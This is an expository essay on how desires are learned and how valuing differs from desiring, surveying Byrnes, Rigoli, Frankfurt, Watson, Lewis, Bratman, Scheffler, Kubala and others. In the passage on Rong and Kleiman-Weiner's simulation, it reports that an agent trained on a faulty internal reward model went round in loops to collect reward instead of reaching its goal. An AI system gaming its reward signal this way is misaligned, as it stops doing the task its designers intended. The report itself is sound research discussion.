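Byrnes uses "innate drive" only for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce rewards, including negative ones. Such a circuit is not a goal, and its trigger may not match any concept a person has. A desire is a learned concept that was active in the mind immediately before a reward and has since seemed good as an end in itself. This definition is narrower than the action-based definition of desire. His examples, both desires of his own, are world peace and a nap.

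To go from wanting a nap to wanting world peace, a person has to be able to combine concepts. Someone who understands war, absence and the whole world can put them together and think of a world without war. The person also has to be able to find a thought rewarding, which Byrnes argues people do constantly. For example, if someone important made a confusing remark an hour ago and you realise only now that it was a compliment, you feel the pleasure now, although nothing around you has changed.

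He uses a spider to explain why a brain would work like this. The genome can build a circuit that produces a negative reward when a big spider is in view, but not one that directly detects a nearby spider that is out of sight. If the brain generalized only after the reward signal, by treating similar situations as similarly bad, the unseen spider would seem frightening at first. But no negative reward would follow, so the brain would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless, and a person could deal with a spider by closing her eyes.

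Byrnes concludes that the brain must also generalise before it produces the reward signal. Learned predictors respond to the thought of a hidden spider because it has much in common with the sight of one, and they set off the innate circuit. The thought then produces a real negative reward, and the fear lasts.

He explains concern for distant people in the same way. Believing that a friend is suffering is unpleasant even when the friend is far away. A principle such as preventing all suffering seems appealing largely because of such reactions and the wish for other people's approval. People can stop the unpleasant signal by helping the friend or by thinking about something else, and they do both, so relieving suffering is not the goal of the circuit behind this concern.

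The spider argument shows that a brain would benefit from this design, which is some reason to think evolution produced it, but not direct evidence. Byrnes presents the circuits as hypotheses, and when a commenter proposed psychological experiments to test his account, he replied that he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out. Until someone traces the neurons, the theory's main support is that it fits a wide range of familiar behaviour.

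### Aims that pay off in many settings

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) offers a mathematical model of how someone could come to organise a whole life around an idea, which a single rewarding thought does not explain. The model starts with what Rigoli calls basic values, experiences that feel good or bad without learning, such as food, pain and other people's admiration. Contextual values lead to those experiences in a particular setting, as the token leads to juice in the laboratory. Ultimate values are general aims or rules that lead to them across many settings.

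Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each aim requires a certain action in each setting, and each action has some chance of leading to a good experience. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the averages assume that Alexander is in each setting equally often.

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
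| Palace | Rally the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
| Public square | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the model, the brain infers which aim most likely led to a good experience. For Alexander, that aim is conquest. He then pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where he would do better to drink. Rigoli suggests that people evolved to choose this way because it saves effort. For example, following the rule "do not lie" is easier than working out the costs and benefits of every statement. Because all this happens unconsciously, Alexander is aware only of wanting to conquer, and he pursues conquest for its own sake.

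In the model, a person can also be devoted to an aim and miserable while pursuing it. People pursue an aim more vigorously the more clearly it beats the alternatives, but their mood depends on how much good experience it brings. A believer who thinks life is for atoning through suffering may atone with great energy, because every alternative seems to lead to hell, and still be unhappy.

Rigoli predicts that people in similar conditions will develop similar ultimate values. This would be hard to test, because admiration counts as a basic value, and almost any aim will be rewarding if the people nearby admire it. Rigoli also suggests that the brain infers a general want from particular ones, though he calls this explanation speculative. In his example, a man has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents, and his brain infers that what he cares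 about is tradition.

### When the person giving the reward leaves

People learn much of what they want from the reactions of others. A child who is praised for sharing may come to like sharing. But the praise stops when the parent leaves the room, and according to the learning rule, the liking should then fade. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, used a computer simulation to explore how the liking might last.

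The learner was a software agent on a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. Each step forward brought a small penalty, and a simulated caregiver gave a much larger reward whenever the agent reached a green square, so the agent learned to go there. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the agent's visits to the green square soon dropped to zero, because moving still brought a penalty and no reward made up for it.

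A second agent used the caregiver's reactions to train an internal model that predicted which actions would earn reward. When the caregiver left, the model supplied the rewards, and the agent reached the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After practising with one obstacle, the agent used the model's rewards to learn to get around five, with no outside reward for reaching the square.

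The method worked only if the agent had learned enough before the caregiver left. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal rewards went up while its visits to the green square went down. It had learned to collect rewards from the faulty model by going round in loops.

The simulation shows that internalised reward can preserve a learned aim in a very simple world. It doesn't show whether children do anything similar. But it offers a way for a want to last without breaking the learning rule, because the agent still received reward from a different source.

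### Whether learned wants fade

Byrnes holds that desires persist only while they keep predicting reward. In *Social drives 1*, he writes that someone who finds a once-loved activity completely miserable may try it one more time, but probably not ten more times. In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued instead that adult motives become independent of the needs they grew out of, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, later grew rich on land and still longed for the sea.

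Laboratory evidence for fading is strong. Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a learned signal if nothing good ever follows it. But the learning may remain even after the behavior stops. Animals that have stopped reacting to a signal often react again when they meet it in a different place or after some time. Those studies measured automatic responses, and it is an open question whether animals also start working for a signal again.

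Behaviour can also persist after someone stops wanting its result. Burton and Balleine distinguish goal-directed actions from habits, which a situation triggers without any thought of the result. Rats tend to shift from goal-directed actions to habits as they practise. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) reports that the effect of tasting a food in a new motivational state depended on how much lever-pressing the rats had done beforehand. A man who still says grace years after losing his faith may be doing it out of habit rather than because he values it.

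The best evidence that wanting can last comes from addiction. According to Robinson and Berridge, heightened "wanting" can persist for months or years after a person stops taking a drug, even without withdrawal symptoms or any expectation of pleasure. But addictive drugs change the dopamine system itself, so addiction may be a poor guide to how people come to love something like the sea.

Rigoli cites a large body of research suggesting that people acquire their ethical values early in life and mostly keep them as adults. Allport's theory would explain this, but so would the learning rule if the rewards continue. A woman who keeps her promises may still earn her colleagues' trust and feel pleased with herself each time. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to find people whose values no longer bring them any reward, which is very difficult if a thought can be rewarding.

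Allport's claim is convincing if it means that a motive can outlive the need that produced it. The sailor no longer needs the wages, just as Parkinson's rats no longer wanted the sugar water. The evidence does not show that a motive can last without any reward. The sailor may enjoy every daydream about the sea, and the learning rule would not make his longing fade just because years have passed. His forecast of reward would fall only if he went back to sea and found that he no longer liked it.

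## Valuing as a kind of desire or judgement

Learning can explain how a former smoker came to crave cigarettes, and perhaps how she came to like keeping her word. But it can't explain why she values keeping her word but doesn't value smoking, even though she desires both and the craving is sometimes stronger. Since about 1970, philosophers have proposed several accounts of how valuing something differs from only desiring it, often in reply to one another.

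### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt began the modern debate in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) by pointing out that people have desires about their own desires. The woman at the office has a first-order desire for a cigarette and a higher-order desire not to want it. Frankfurt was mainly interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

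A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he knew what their craving felt like. The doctor wants to crave the drug, but he does not want to take it.

Frankfurt also described three addicts, all of whom take the drug.

| Addict | First-order desires | Which desire he wants to win |
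|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Craves the drug; also wants to abstain | The desire to abstain |
| Willing | Craves the drug | The craving |
| Wanton | Craves the drug; may also want to abstain | He doesn't care |

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but he gives in to the craving. The philosopher Owen Flanagan describes this from his own experience in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict*. He sincerely told his family and the professionals treating him that he wanted not to use, but he kept using.

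Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton." A wanton addict may be clever about getting his drug, but he has no preference about which of his motives he acts on.

The willing addict likes his craving and would try to restore it if it faded, but his will is not free in Frankfurt's sense. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a short guide to the paper, explains that a person has free will to the extent that her second-order volitions help determine which desire moves her. The willing addict has the will he wants only by luck, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not.

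Frankfurt's subject was freedom, but other philosophers have used his idea to explain valuing. On their account, a person values something if she desires it and wants that desire to move her to act. Sayre-McCord and Smith set out and criticise this account in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One’s Own*, and note that Frankfurt came to reject this use of his idea.

On this account, hunger is only a desire to eat, and valuing a meal takes a further desire that the hunger should prevail. A person can easily value what a drive moves her toward. Someone who arrives at a restaurant glad of her appetite is much like the willing addict. Matthen's hungry examiner doesn't want his hunger to prevail at one o'clock, when the examination begins, though he may be happy for it to do so at three.

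### The regress objection

It is unclear why a desire should count for more because it is about another desire. Suppose the woman at the office thinks she has become priggish since she gave up smoking, and wishes she minded her craving less. This third-order desire conflicts with her second-order desire to be rid of the craving. If only a higher-order desire can settle which of the two reflects what she values, she needs a fourth-order desire, then a fifth, and so on. If the series stops, something other than the last desire's order must explain its authority.

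In *Free Agency*, the American philosopher Gary Watson (1975) objected that higher-order desires are still desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could even be a wanton about her second-order desires, if she had several and did not care which won. In his introduction to the anthology *Free Will*, Watson (1982) added that Frankfurt had the explanation backwards, because a higher-order desire has special authority only if the person already identifies with it. It therefore cannot explain what identifying with a desire is.

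Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed how people make decisions. People usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than surveying their desires and picking one to act on. They may settle on something they had no desire for until then. The woman at the office thinks about her colleague and the deadline, not about herself. Once she decides to stay, she will want her wish to stay to prevail over her wish to leave, but this higher-order desire results from her evaluation and adds no authority to it.

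### Valuing as judging something good

Watson's alternative draws on a disagreement between Plato and David Hume about what reason does. Hume thought that reason finds out what is true and works out how to get what a person already wants. Plato thought that reason also judges what is good, and that such a judgement can itself move a person to act. Watson illustrates the difference with the standard way of rating an action in decision theory:

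expected desirability = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman gives the finished application a value of 10 and dinner at the usual time a value of 4. If she stays, the application has a 90 per cent chance of being ready, so staying scores 9. If she leaves, she is sure of her dinner and her colleague has a 30 per cent chance of managing alone, so leaving scores 4 + 3 = 7. On both Hume's and Plato's accounts, she can use reason to do this arithmetic, but only on Plato's does she also use it to decide that the application deserves a 10. The cigarette adds nothing to either total, however much she craves it, because she sees nothing good in smoking it.

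Two of Watson's examples show that a person can strongly want to do something they see no good in, not even a small good outweighed by the good of refraining. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing humiliatingly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet.

People can be estranged from lasting desires too. Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is good but that a celibate life would fulfil him more, so he knows he is giving something up. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and believes he loses nothing by abstaining. Watson admits that cases like the second man's are probably rare. More often, people see some good in what they want but want it more than they value it. The woman could judge that staying is better and still go home because she is so hungry.

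One objection is that an unsatisfied desire is unpleasant, which gives a person some reason to satisfy any desire she has. Watson accepts this but replies that it is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and that a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that just as well. A nicotine patch would relieve the woman's craving, but if she took a pill that stopped her caring about promises and then broke hers, she would still have let her colleague down.

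For Watson, hunger and valuing have different sources, even when they are directed at the same thing. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she needs nourishment or because eating is pleasant. Her hunger comes from the state of her body and can persist whatever she judges to be good. Her values are the principles and ends she would defend as part of a good life, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself. Watson specifies a cool moment because a desire can distort a person's judgement while it lasts. During a craving, she may think a cigarette well worth having, then regret that thought ten minutes later.

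On this account, people can still value what their drives move them to do. Watson points out that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. Without hunger, we would value eating for little more than its nourishment. Yet many people would be uneasy about losing their hunger and living on tasteless capsules. They value having the appetite as well as satisfying it, just as a eunuch may regret the loss of his sexual desires.

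Watson also excludes from a person's values some motives that have nothing to do with drives. Someone brought up to think divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any reason to stay married. His aversion is learned, and he might express it in moral language, but in Watson's view it is no more one of his values than hunger is. The same is true of a man's feeling that he ought to pray after he has lost his faith.

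This account may face a regress of its own, since a person who can stand back from a desire can perhaps also stand back from a judgement. Watson answers that she can reject any particular principle, but only on the basis of others she accepts. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no point of view from which to reject anything. In *Aligning with the Good*, Mitchell-Yellin describes how such scrutiny might work: a person considers how her judgements about what she has reason to do fit with her judgements about what is worthwhile. If she thought that dancing was worthless but that she had good reason to take it up, she would have a conflict to resolve.

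This is an advantage over a stack of desires, since one judgement can count as evidence against another. But it doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because people can't always tell a judgement they hold from one they merely repeat. The man with the aversion to divorce may sincerely say that divorce is wicked. To find out whether he values marriage or was only trained to condemn divorce, someone would have to ask him for his reasons and see how he responds.

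### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in the 1971 paper. He said that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires, which leaves no further question about her higher-order desires. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher does not show that there was nothing higher to consider.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt gave a better answer by comparing the commitment with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep rechecking the total forever, but once she is confident that another check would give the same result, stopping is not arbitrary. In the same way, a person can stop asking whether she wants to have a desire when she is wholehearted about it, meaning that she has no conflict left to resolve. Frankfurt later described this condition as being satisfied with the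 desire.

This does stop the regress, because being satisfied is the absence of any pressure to change, not another desire that would itself need support. Bas Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that Frankfurt's replies solve the problem of infinite regress, but argues that they fail as tests of what makes someone a person, because identification is too strict a requirement and satisfaction is too weak.

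Being satisfied with a desire also seems insufficient for valuing something. A person may have no inner conflict because she has thought carefully, but also because she is exhausted or has never considered the matter. Watson mentions the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to like the lives it assigns them. These citizens could be perfectly satisfied with their desires. Watson raises them as a problem about freedom, and admits that the problem affects his own account. They are less of a problem for a theory of valuing, because people can value what others trained them to value.

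Sayre-McCord and Smith describe someone who has a desire and wants it to be effective, but who believes she would lose one or both of these desires if she thought clearly and knew more. Her higher-order desires need not conflict with this. Yet it is hard to believe that she values what she wants, since she expects that she would stop wanting it on reflection. If that is right, wholeheartedness determines which desire prevails without a struggle, but not whether the person regards its object as good.

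Sayre-McCord and Smith also question whether higher-order approval is what makes a desire someone's own. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire for drink not to determine what she does, and that desire may still be a central part of who she is. They propose that a desire is a person's own if it is robust, that is, if it stays stable through new experience, information and reflection. The alcoholic's case shows that a robust desire need not be a value, and a value need not be robust either. They describe a student who comes home from college every couple of months with different ideals, a vegetarian and socialist on one visit and a vegan and communist on the next. She may value each set while it lasts. Stability is therefore no better than satisfaction at separating values from drives, since drives such as hunger are among the most stable desires people have.

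### Valuing as wanting to want

The American philosopher David Lewis also explained valuing in terms of higher-order desires, but his aim was to explain value, not freedom. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) proposed that something is a value, meaning that it is in fact valuable, if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

Lewis's definition of value would be circular if valuing a thing meant judging it to be valuable, so he needed an account of valuing that did not mention goodness. He thought that valuing could not be ordinary desire, because a thoughtful addict may desire his daze without valuing it, and may hate himself for desiring it. The addict instead values an ordinary, sober state of mind, which he does not desire but wishes he did. Lewis concluded that to value something is to desire to desire it.

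The ideal condition for valuing something is what Lewis called the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether a quiet life in the country is valuable, a person would have to imagine living it in as much detail as possible, including the mud in February and the friends who no longer visit, and see whether she still wanted to want it. Watson remarked that someone with no appetite for food or drink could never fully understand the value other people attach to dining, perhaps because such a person could not imagine the experience fully enough.

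Lewis's theory makes what is valuable depend on human psychology. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, since they may value something only because they have never properly imagined it. But the theory raises the worry that if people had been disposed to want to want cruelty, cruelty would have been good. Lewis denied that his theory implies this, though he conceded that it comes "too close for comfort".

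On this account, hunger differs from valuing because it is a desire to eat, not a desire to desire. A person can also value eating, if she wants to keep wanting food. The account also works well for people who have lost a desire. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that people who are tired, ill or in despair may see all the good they could do and have no desire to do it. A depressed woman who no longer wants to see her friends may desperately wish that she did. It seems right to say that she still values them, and Lewis's account allows this.

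The account has more trouble with desires that are useful to have. A patient who has lost her appetite during an illness may want to feel hungry because it would help her put on weight. She wants to want her dinner, but she values it only as a means to health. Similarly, a man whose new employer loves opera may find opera tedious but want to acquire a taste for it because it would help his career. If wanting to want something were enough for valuing it, he would already value opera. Imagining opera more fully would not solve the problem, since he could picture a whole performance and still want the taste for the sake of promotion.

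A defender of Lewis can reply that the higher-order desire must be final, not instrumental. This answers the cases of the patient and the ambitious employee, but not that of a man who admires passionate people. He wants, for its own sake, to be someone who longs for opera, though a passion for steam engines might please him just as much. He values having a passion, and may still see nothing good in opera.

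To exclude him, Lewis's defender would have to add that the person wants to desire the thing because of something about it. But this comes close to saying that she wants to want opera because she thinks opera is good, and the definition was meant to explain valuing without relying on that belief. The desire to desire something is better treated as a common sign of valuing it than as what valuing is.

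Judgement alone is not enough either. Smith gives the example of a rule of etiquette that a letter written in the third person requires an answer in the third person. Someone can know this rule without caring about it or, as Smith says, recognise it without embracing it. Smith thinks that judging something to be desirable is different, because a person who makes that judgement and has no desire to act on it is in some way irrational. He explains Stocker's cases by saying that despair and exhaustion interfere with a connection between judgement and desire that holds in a rational person.

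Years later, Sayre-McCord and Smith combined the two elements, holding that a person values something when she desires it and believes that it is good. The squash player has the desire without the belief, so he doesn't value hurting his opponent. Smith had once held that the belief is enough, but he gave that view up because someone with no desire at all for a thing does not seem to value it. On the combined account, hunger alone is not valuing, but a hungry person can value her dinner if she also thinks it good. The account is less convincing about the depressed woman. If she has lost all desire to see her friends, the account implies that she has stopped valuing them, unless wishing she wanted to see them counts as the relevant kind of desire.

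### Valuing as a policy

The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed another account in *Valuing and the Will* (2000). He argued that besides desires and beliefs, people have policies, which are general intentions about how to act in recurring situations. Some policies are about deliberation itself, such as a policy of giving weight to one consideration when deciding what to do and none to another. On Bratman's view, to value something is roughly to have a policy of treating it, or one's desire for it, as a reason.

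The woman at the office has a policy of counting a promise as a reason to do what she promised. She has no such policy about her craving, and may even have a policy of ignoring it. The craving can still distract her or lead her to go to the shop, but she does not count it as a reason to go.

A policy is a higher-order attitude, so Watson's question applies to it too: why should it count as the person's own standpoint any more than a desire does? Bratman answers that policies make a person's life consistent over time by connecting what she decided last year with what she is doing now and will do next month. Without something of this sort, she could hardly carry out a long project or be relied on by others. This answer doesn't depend on how high in the order a policy is. Bratman adds that the policy must not conflict with her other policies about what to treat as a reason. This resembles Frankfurt's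 satisfaction, but Bratman requires the absence of conflict in an attitude that already helps organize her life.

He also had a reason not to rely on judgement, which often leaves matters open. Someone may think that a life in medicine and a life in music would be equally good. She can't live both, and further thought about their merits may not favour either. If she commits herself to music, without having discovered that it is better, she will give practising a weight in her decisions that she does not give to anatomy. So two people may agree about what is good and still differ in what they have made important in their own lives.

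Hunger gives a person a desire to eat whether or not she has a policy of giving that desire any weight. But she can adopt such a policy, for example by treating hunger as a good reason to stop work and have lunch. Someone fasting for religious reasons might have a policy of treating hunger as no reason to eat before sunset but as a reason afterwards, even though the desire could be the same at both times. Bratman's account handles this case well because it distinguishes the desire to eat from the weight a person gives it.

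Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a dilemma for Bratman. Can a person have a policy of treating something as a reason while believing that it is not one? If she can, the policy doesn't seem to amount to valuing. For example, a man might always give weight to his horoscope when he makes plans, although he is convinced that astrology is nonsense. His policy may be stable and may organise his whole week, but he does not seem to value following the stars. If she can't, that is probably because having the policy already involves believing that the thing is a reason, and so Bratman's account depends on the kind of judgement he wanted to avoid.

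The dilemma is a good reason to think that valuing something involves seeing good in it. However, it does not answer the case of the musician, who sees good in both careers but is committed to only one. Her case suggests that judgement limits what a person can value, but that something else, perhaps something like a policy, could determine how much of her life she will give to it.

### Commitment to what one does not judge best

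In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that his earlier account of valuing was too rationalistic, because it conflated valuing something with judging it good. A person can judge something good without caring about it. She can also do something wholeheartedly because it is fun or thrilling, even though she does not judge it best. She may think it a pity that it isn't the best thing to do, yet do it without regret.

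*Receptivity and the Will* (2009) distinguishes two ways people can depart from their better judgement. In incontinence, a person judges that she ought to do one thing and, without changing her mind, chooses another. In weakness, she makes a resolution and then fails to carry it out. The cases that troubled Watson belong with incontinence, because the person does what she has chosen but her choice conflicts with her judgement. Unlike in the usual examples of incontinence, she is not at odds with herself about it.

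A climber might think that, all things considered, she ought to spend the weekend finishing a report, yet happily go to the mountains instead. On Watson's original account, her judgement represents her point of view, so her desire to climb should be an obstacle to it. But unlike the unwilling addict, she is not fighting her desire, and she might mention climbing first if someone asked what mattered to her.

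Watson has to give up the idea that a person's verdict about what is best always shows what she stands for, but he can keep other parts of his account. The climber's case does not show that people can value what they consider worthless, because she probably sees something good in climbing. The mother's urge to drown her child and the squash player's urge to injure his opponent are still desires for things they do not value. The same concession applies to drives. A man who thinks it would be wiser to skip the second helping, but takes it with delight, may value that meal more than his verdict suggests.

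If a person can be fully committed to something without judging it best, her commitment must consist partly in something other than that judgement. Bratman's policies are one candidate, but the climber may never have adopted a policy about climbing. She may just love it. In his later work, Frankfurt (2005) treats love, alongside reason, as a source of decisive motives, and other philosophers have based accounts of valuing on caring and emotion.

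## Valuing as caring

A person can judge something valuable without valuing it. A man might be convinced that opera is one of the great art forms, because he has read about it and believes the people who love it, and still have no wish to hear any. The music does not move him, and he would not miss the opera house if it closed.

This need not be irrational. Kubala (2017) points out in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* that people have limited time and feeling, so they can value only so many things, but they can judge any number of things to be valuable. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, gives the example of a music lover who learns in a college course that death metal has musical merit. She goes to several concerts, then decides that it isn't for her and that the headaches are not worth it.

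Such cases count against the view that valuing something is simply judging it good. Watson gave up this view partly because people can judge something good without being moved to act. Several philosophers think the man doesn't value opera because he isn't emotionally involved with it.

### Scheffler's four conditions

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler set out an influential account of this kind in *Valuing* (2010). He held that valuing something for its own sake involves:

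- a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited
- a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action, in situations where they are relevant.

Suppose the woman who stayed late at the office has been friends with Ruth since school. She believes the friendship is good and worth keeping up. She is pleased when Ruth rings and hurt when Ruth forgets her birthday. She is frightened when Ruth has a biopsy and relieved when the result is clear. These very different emotions all come from one attachment.

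She also experiences these emotions as merited. A biopsy seems to her something to fear. A nervous flyer, by contrast, may be terrified during take-off while thinking there is nothing to fear. Someone who cries at the opera and is embarrassed by his tears is in a similar position.

The friendship also gives the woman reasons to act. She keeps Saturday free to help Ruth move house, although plenty of strangers are moving that day too. But if she has to choose a supplier for her employer, she should not favour Ruth's firm, and she can ignore the friendship in that decision without valuing it any less.

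If she believed in the friendship and always turned up to help, but felt nothing at the news of the biopsy, she would seem to be doing her duty by Ruth. If she had the right feelings but never made time for Ruth, we might call her sentimental. The conditions also explain how she can think her colleague's friendships are as good as her own without valuing them in the same way. She would be sorry to hear that one of them had ended, but she would not lie awake over it.

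### Valuing without believing valuable

Kubala accepts the conditions about emotions and reasons but argues that a person can value something without believing it valuable. His main example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless. Rafael believes that athletes earn far more than their usefulness to society justifies, fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators are mostly wasting their time.

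Rafael is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and gets caught up in it. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the German players and discusses them with friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany loses, and he isn't ashamed of either feeling. It has not occurred to him that he now values football, so he has formed no new belief about its worth.

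One could object that Rafael must be ready to believe that football is valuable, even if he hasn't yet had the thought. Kubala replies that being ready to form a belief is not the same as having one. Besides, the only evidence of this readiness is the change in Rafael's feelings and behaviour, so that change would explain why we credit him with the belief, rather than the belief explaining the change.

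Later, someone points out how much time Rafael spends on football and asks whether it is a worthy pursuit. He still says no. Perhaps he only values the excitement of the tournament, which brings people together. Kubala suggests checking whether he keeps following football after the tournament. If he does, he probably values football itself.

Kubala makes the same argument about a trashy television show. A viewer looks forward to it, watches it regularly and would be upset if the channel cancelled it, but he can't name anything good about it. It helps him relax, but he doesn't seem to value it only as a means to relaxing. People give up a mere means without a sense of loss when something else works as well, and this viewer still wants this show even though he admits that other trashy shows would probably relax him more.

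The best reply on Scheffler's behalf starts from a view he considered in a passage that Jahn and Beck (2023) highlight in *Do you believe in Deep Down?* On this view, believing that something is valuable partly means believing that one's emotions about it are merited. So if the viewer thinks the loss of his show merits sadness, he already believes to some extent that the show is valuable, whatever he says when asked. Scheffler conceded that people who hold this view can drop the separate belief that the thing is valuable from his list and keep the rest. He was reluctant to drop it himself because the view depends on whether valuing is a more basic notion than believing valuable, which philosophers dispute.

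This reply also applies to the man who doesn't care for opera. He can believe that other people's tears at the opera are merited without crying himself.

Kubala denies that emotions seem merited only when people think well of their objects. Anger at an insult seems appropriate, for example, though nobody thinks the insult was good. But the anger seems appropriate because the insult was bad, and sadness at losing a show should likewise seem appropriate only if something about the show was good. Kubala suggests that the viewer's emotional vulnerability to the show might be reason enough for sadness. That can't be right, since the nervous flyer is just as vulnerable to take-off and doesn't think it merits terror.

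So Rafael probably sees something good in football, such as skill or suspense, and denies only that it deserves so much of people's time and money. Even so, Kubala's examples give a reason not to rely on what people say about their values, because someone can sincerely call a pursuit worthless and still value it.

### What connects the parts of valuing

A person can have several elements of valuing something without valuing it, if those elements are unrelated. Zhang imagines Peta, who thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious and a better source of vitamins than fruit. She is eating one, but only because her friends bet that she would. Without the bet, she would hardly ever want one. She desires the sandwich and judges it good, so on Sayre-McCord and Smith's combined account she seems to value it. But her good opinion of it has almost nothing to do with why she wants it.

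Hunger can produce the same mismatch. In another version of the story, Peta wants a snack at work, but the vending machine is broken and it is too hot to go out, so she takes an ice cream sandwich from the office freezer. She enjoys it, but she acts on a craving for a snack, and her opinion of ice cream may play no part. Zhang calls this one-off valuing and doubts that it is valuing at all. Peter, another customer, comes to the shop every Sunday because he thinks ice cream sandwiches are good, and he would be upset if he had to give them up for his health. His judgement, desire and emotions belong together.

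The philosopher Jeffrey Seidman holds that to value something is to care about it, and that caring consists of two dispositions. A person who cares about something tends to pay attention to it, and so to facts that bear on it, and she tends to respond to the reasons those facts seem to give her.

Seidman uses this to explain why such different emotions accompany one another. The biopsy is a reason for fear and the clear result is a reason for relief, so a friend who keeps paying attention to Ruth will usually feel both. Seidman thinks that no special rule is needed. A rival theory, which he attributes to Bennett Helm, explains the pattern by rules of rational consistency, under which the woman ought to be relieved by the clear result if she was afraid for Ruth before it.

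Many of these reasons are optional. A stranger's baby gives people a reason to feel delight, but nothing is wrong with someone who walks past without feeling any. Opera can likewise give a man reasons for joy and sorrow even if he never responds to them.

Caring also affects what a person believes, though not necessarily what they believe is valuable in general. Seidman writes of seeing something as important, which Zhang explains as a disposition to believe that facts about it are reasons for oneself. Rafael seems to have this disposition, since he treats the time of the next match as a reason to leave work promptly, even though he denies that football is worth anything.

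Seeing something as important in this sense helps to distinguish caring from craving, since both direct attention. A woman who has just quit smoking may notice every ashtray in the street without seeing smoking as important in this sense.

Seidman's account of caring may be too broad to be an account of valuing. He accepts that someone who hates racism, and constantly notices and reacts to it, cares about racism, but she doesn't value it. A defender could say that she values equality, or the people whom racism harms, but would then need to explain why she counts as valuing these and not racism. The obvious explanation is that she thinks they are good, which brings back the belief that Kubala wanted to do without.

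*Five Theses About Caring* also defends the claim that to care is to value. It argues that caring is a psychological state of its own kind by ruling out belief, desire and emotion in turn. That would explain why attempts to reduce caring to one of these keep facing counterexamples, but it leaves much of what caring is unexplained.

### Valuing as having a sentiment

Rossi and Tappolet (2026), in *Valuings as Sentiments*, object to the accounts based on desire, belief and caring, and to combinations of them. They propose that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, meaning a lasting disposition rather than a passing feeling. Love is the usual example. The woman's fear for Ruth lasts until the biopsy result, but her affection for Ruth began before the fear and continues after it.

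The cases of the smoker and the opera house already show why neither desire nor belief is enough on its own. The disagreement with the caring accounts is subtler, because caring also involves emotion. Rossi and Tappolet object that standard emotional accounts identify valuing with a single state, such as care, when there are as many ways of valuing things as there are types of sentiment. Their view has some appeal. A chess player may love her brother, admire a dead grandmaster and respect an opponent she dislikes, and it seems forced to describe these attitudes as different amounts of the same thing.

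The account also fits things that people value for personal reasons. Philosophy News gives the example of a necklace that is precious to its owner because it was her grandmother's. An identical necklace in a shop would mean nothing to her. She treasures hers out of love for her grandmother, and she needn't think that anyone else has reason to treasure it.

But not every sentiment is a way of valuing something. Hatred can last as long as love and produce just as many emotions, so the sentiment account has to exclude it somehow. Unwelcome love is a harder case. A woman may still love a man who treated her badly, think him unworthy of it and wish she could stop. She values him on the sentiment account, because she loves him, but not on Scheffler's, because she no longer experiences her longing as merited. Neither answer is obviously wrong, but Scheffler's better explains why her love has become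 something like a craving to her.

### Whether valuing can survive depression

If valuing depends on emotions and behaviour, a person who temporarily loses them may seem to stop valuing what he values. Jahn and Beck discuss the case of Barak, who is at first a devoted partner to Abby. Over the years, he has trouble at work, loses touch with his friends and develops health problems. He starts to forget what Abby needs. Eventually he becomes seriously depressed, makes no effort to settle their quarrels and barely reacts to what happens to her. Yet he sincerely says that he still values their partnership.

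Jahn and Beck distinguish two views of what valuing is. On the surface account, valuing consists entirely of dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways. A person can value something without having all of these dispositions, but Barak has lost so many that he no longer values the partnership. On the layer account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents something as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects. Barak may still be in that state, and his sincere statement is evidence that he is. Scheffler's conditions are compatible with both views, since he says only that valuing "involves" them.

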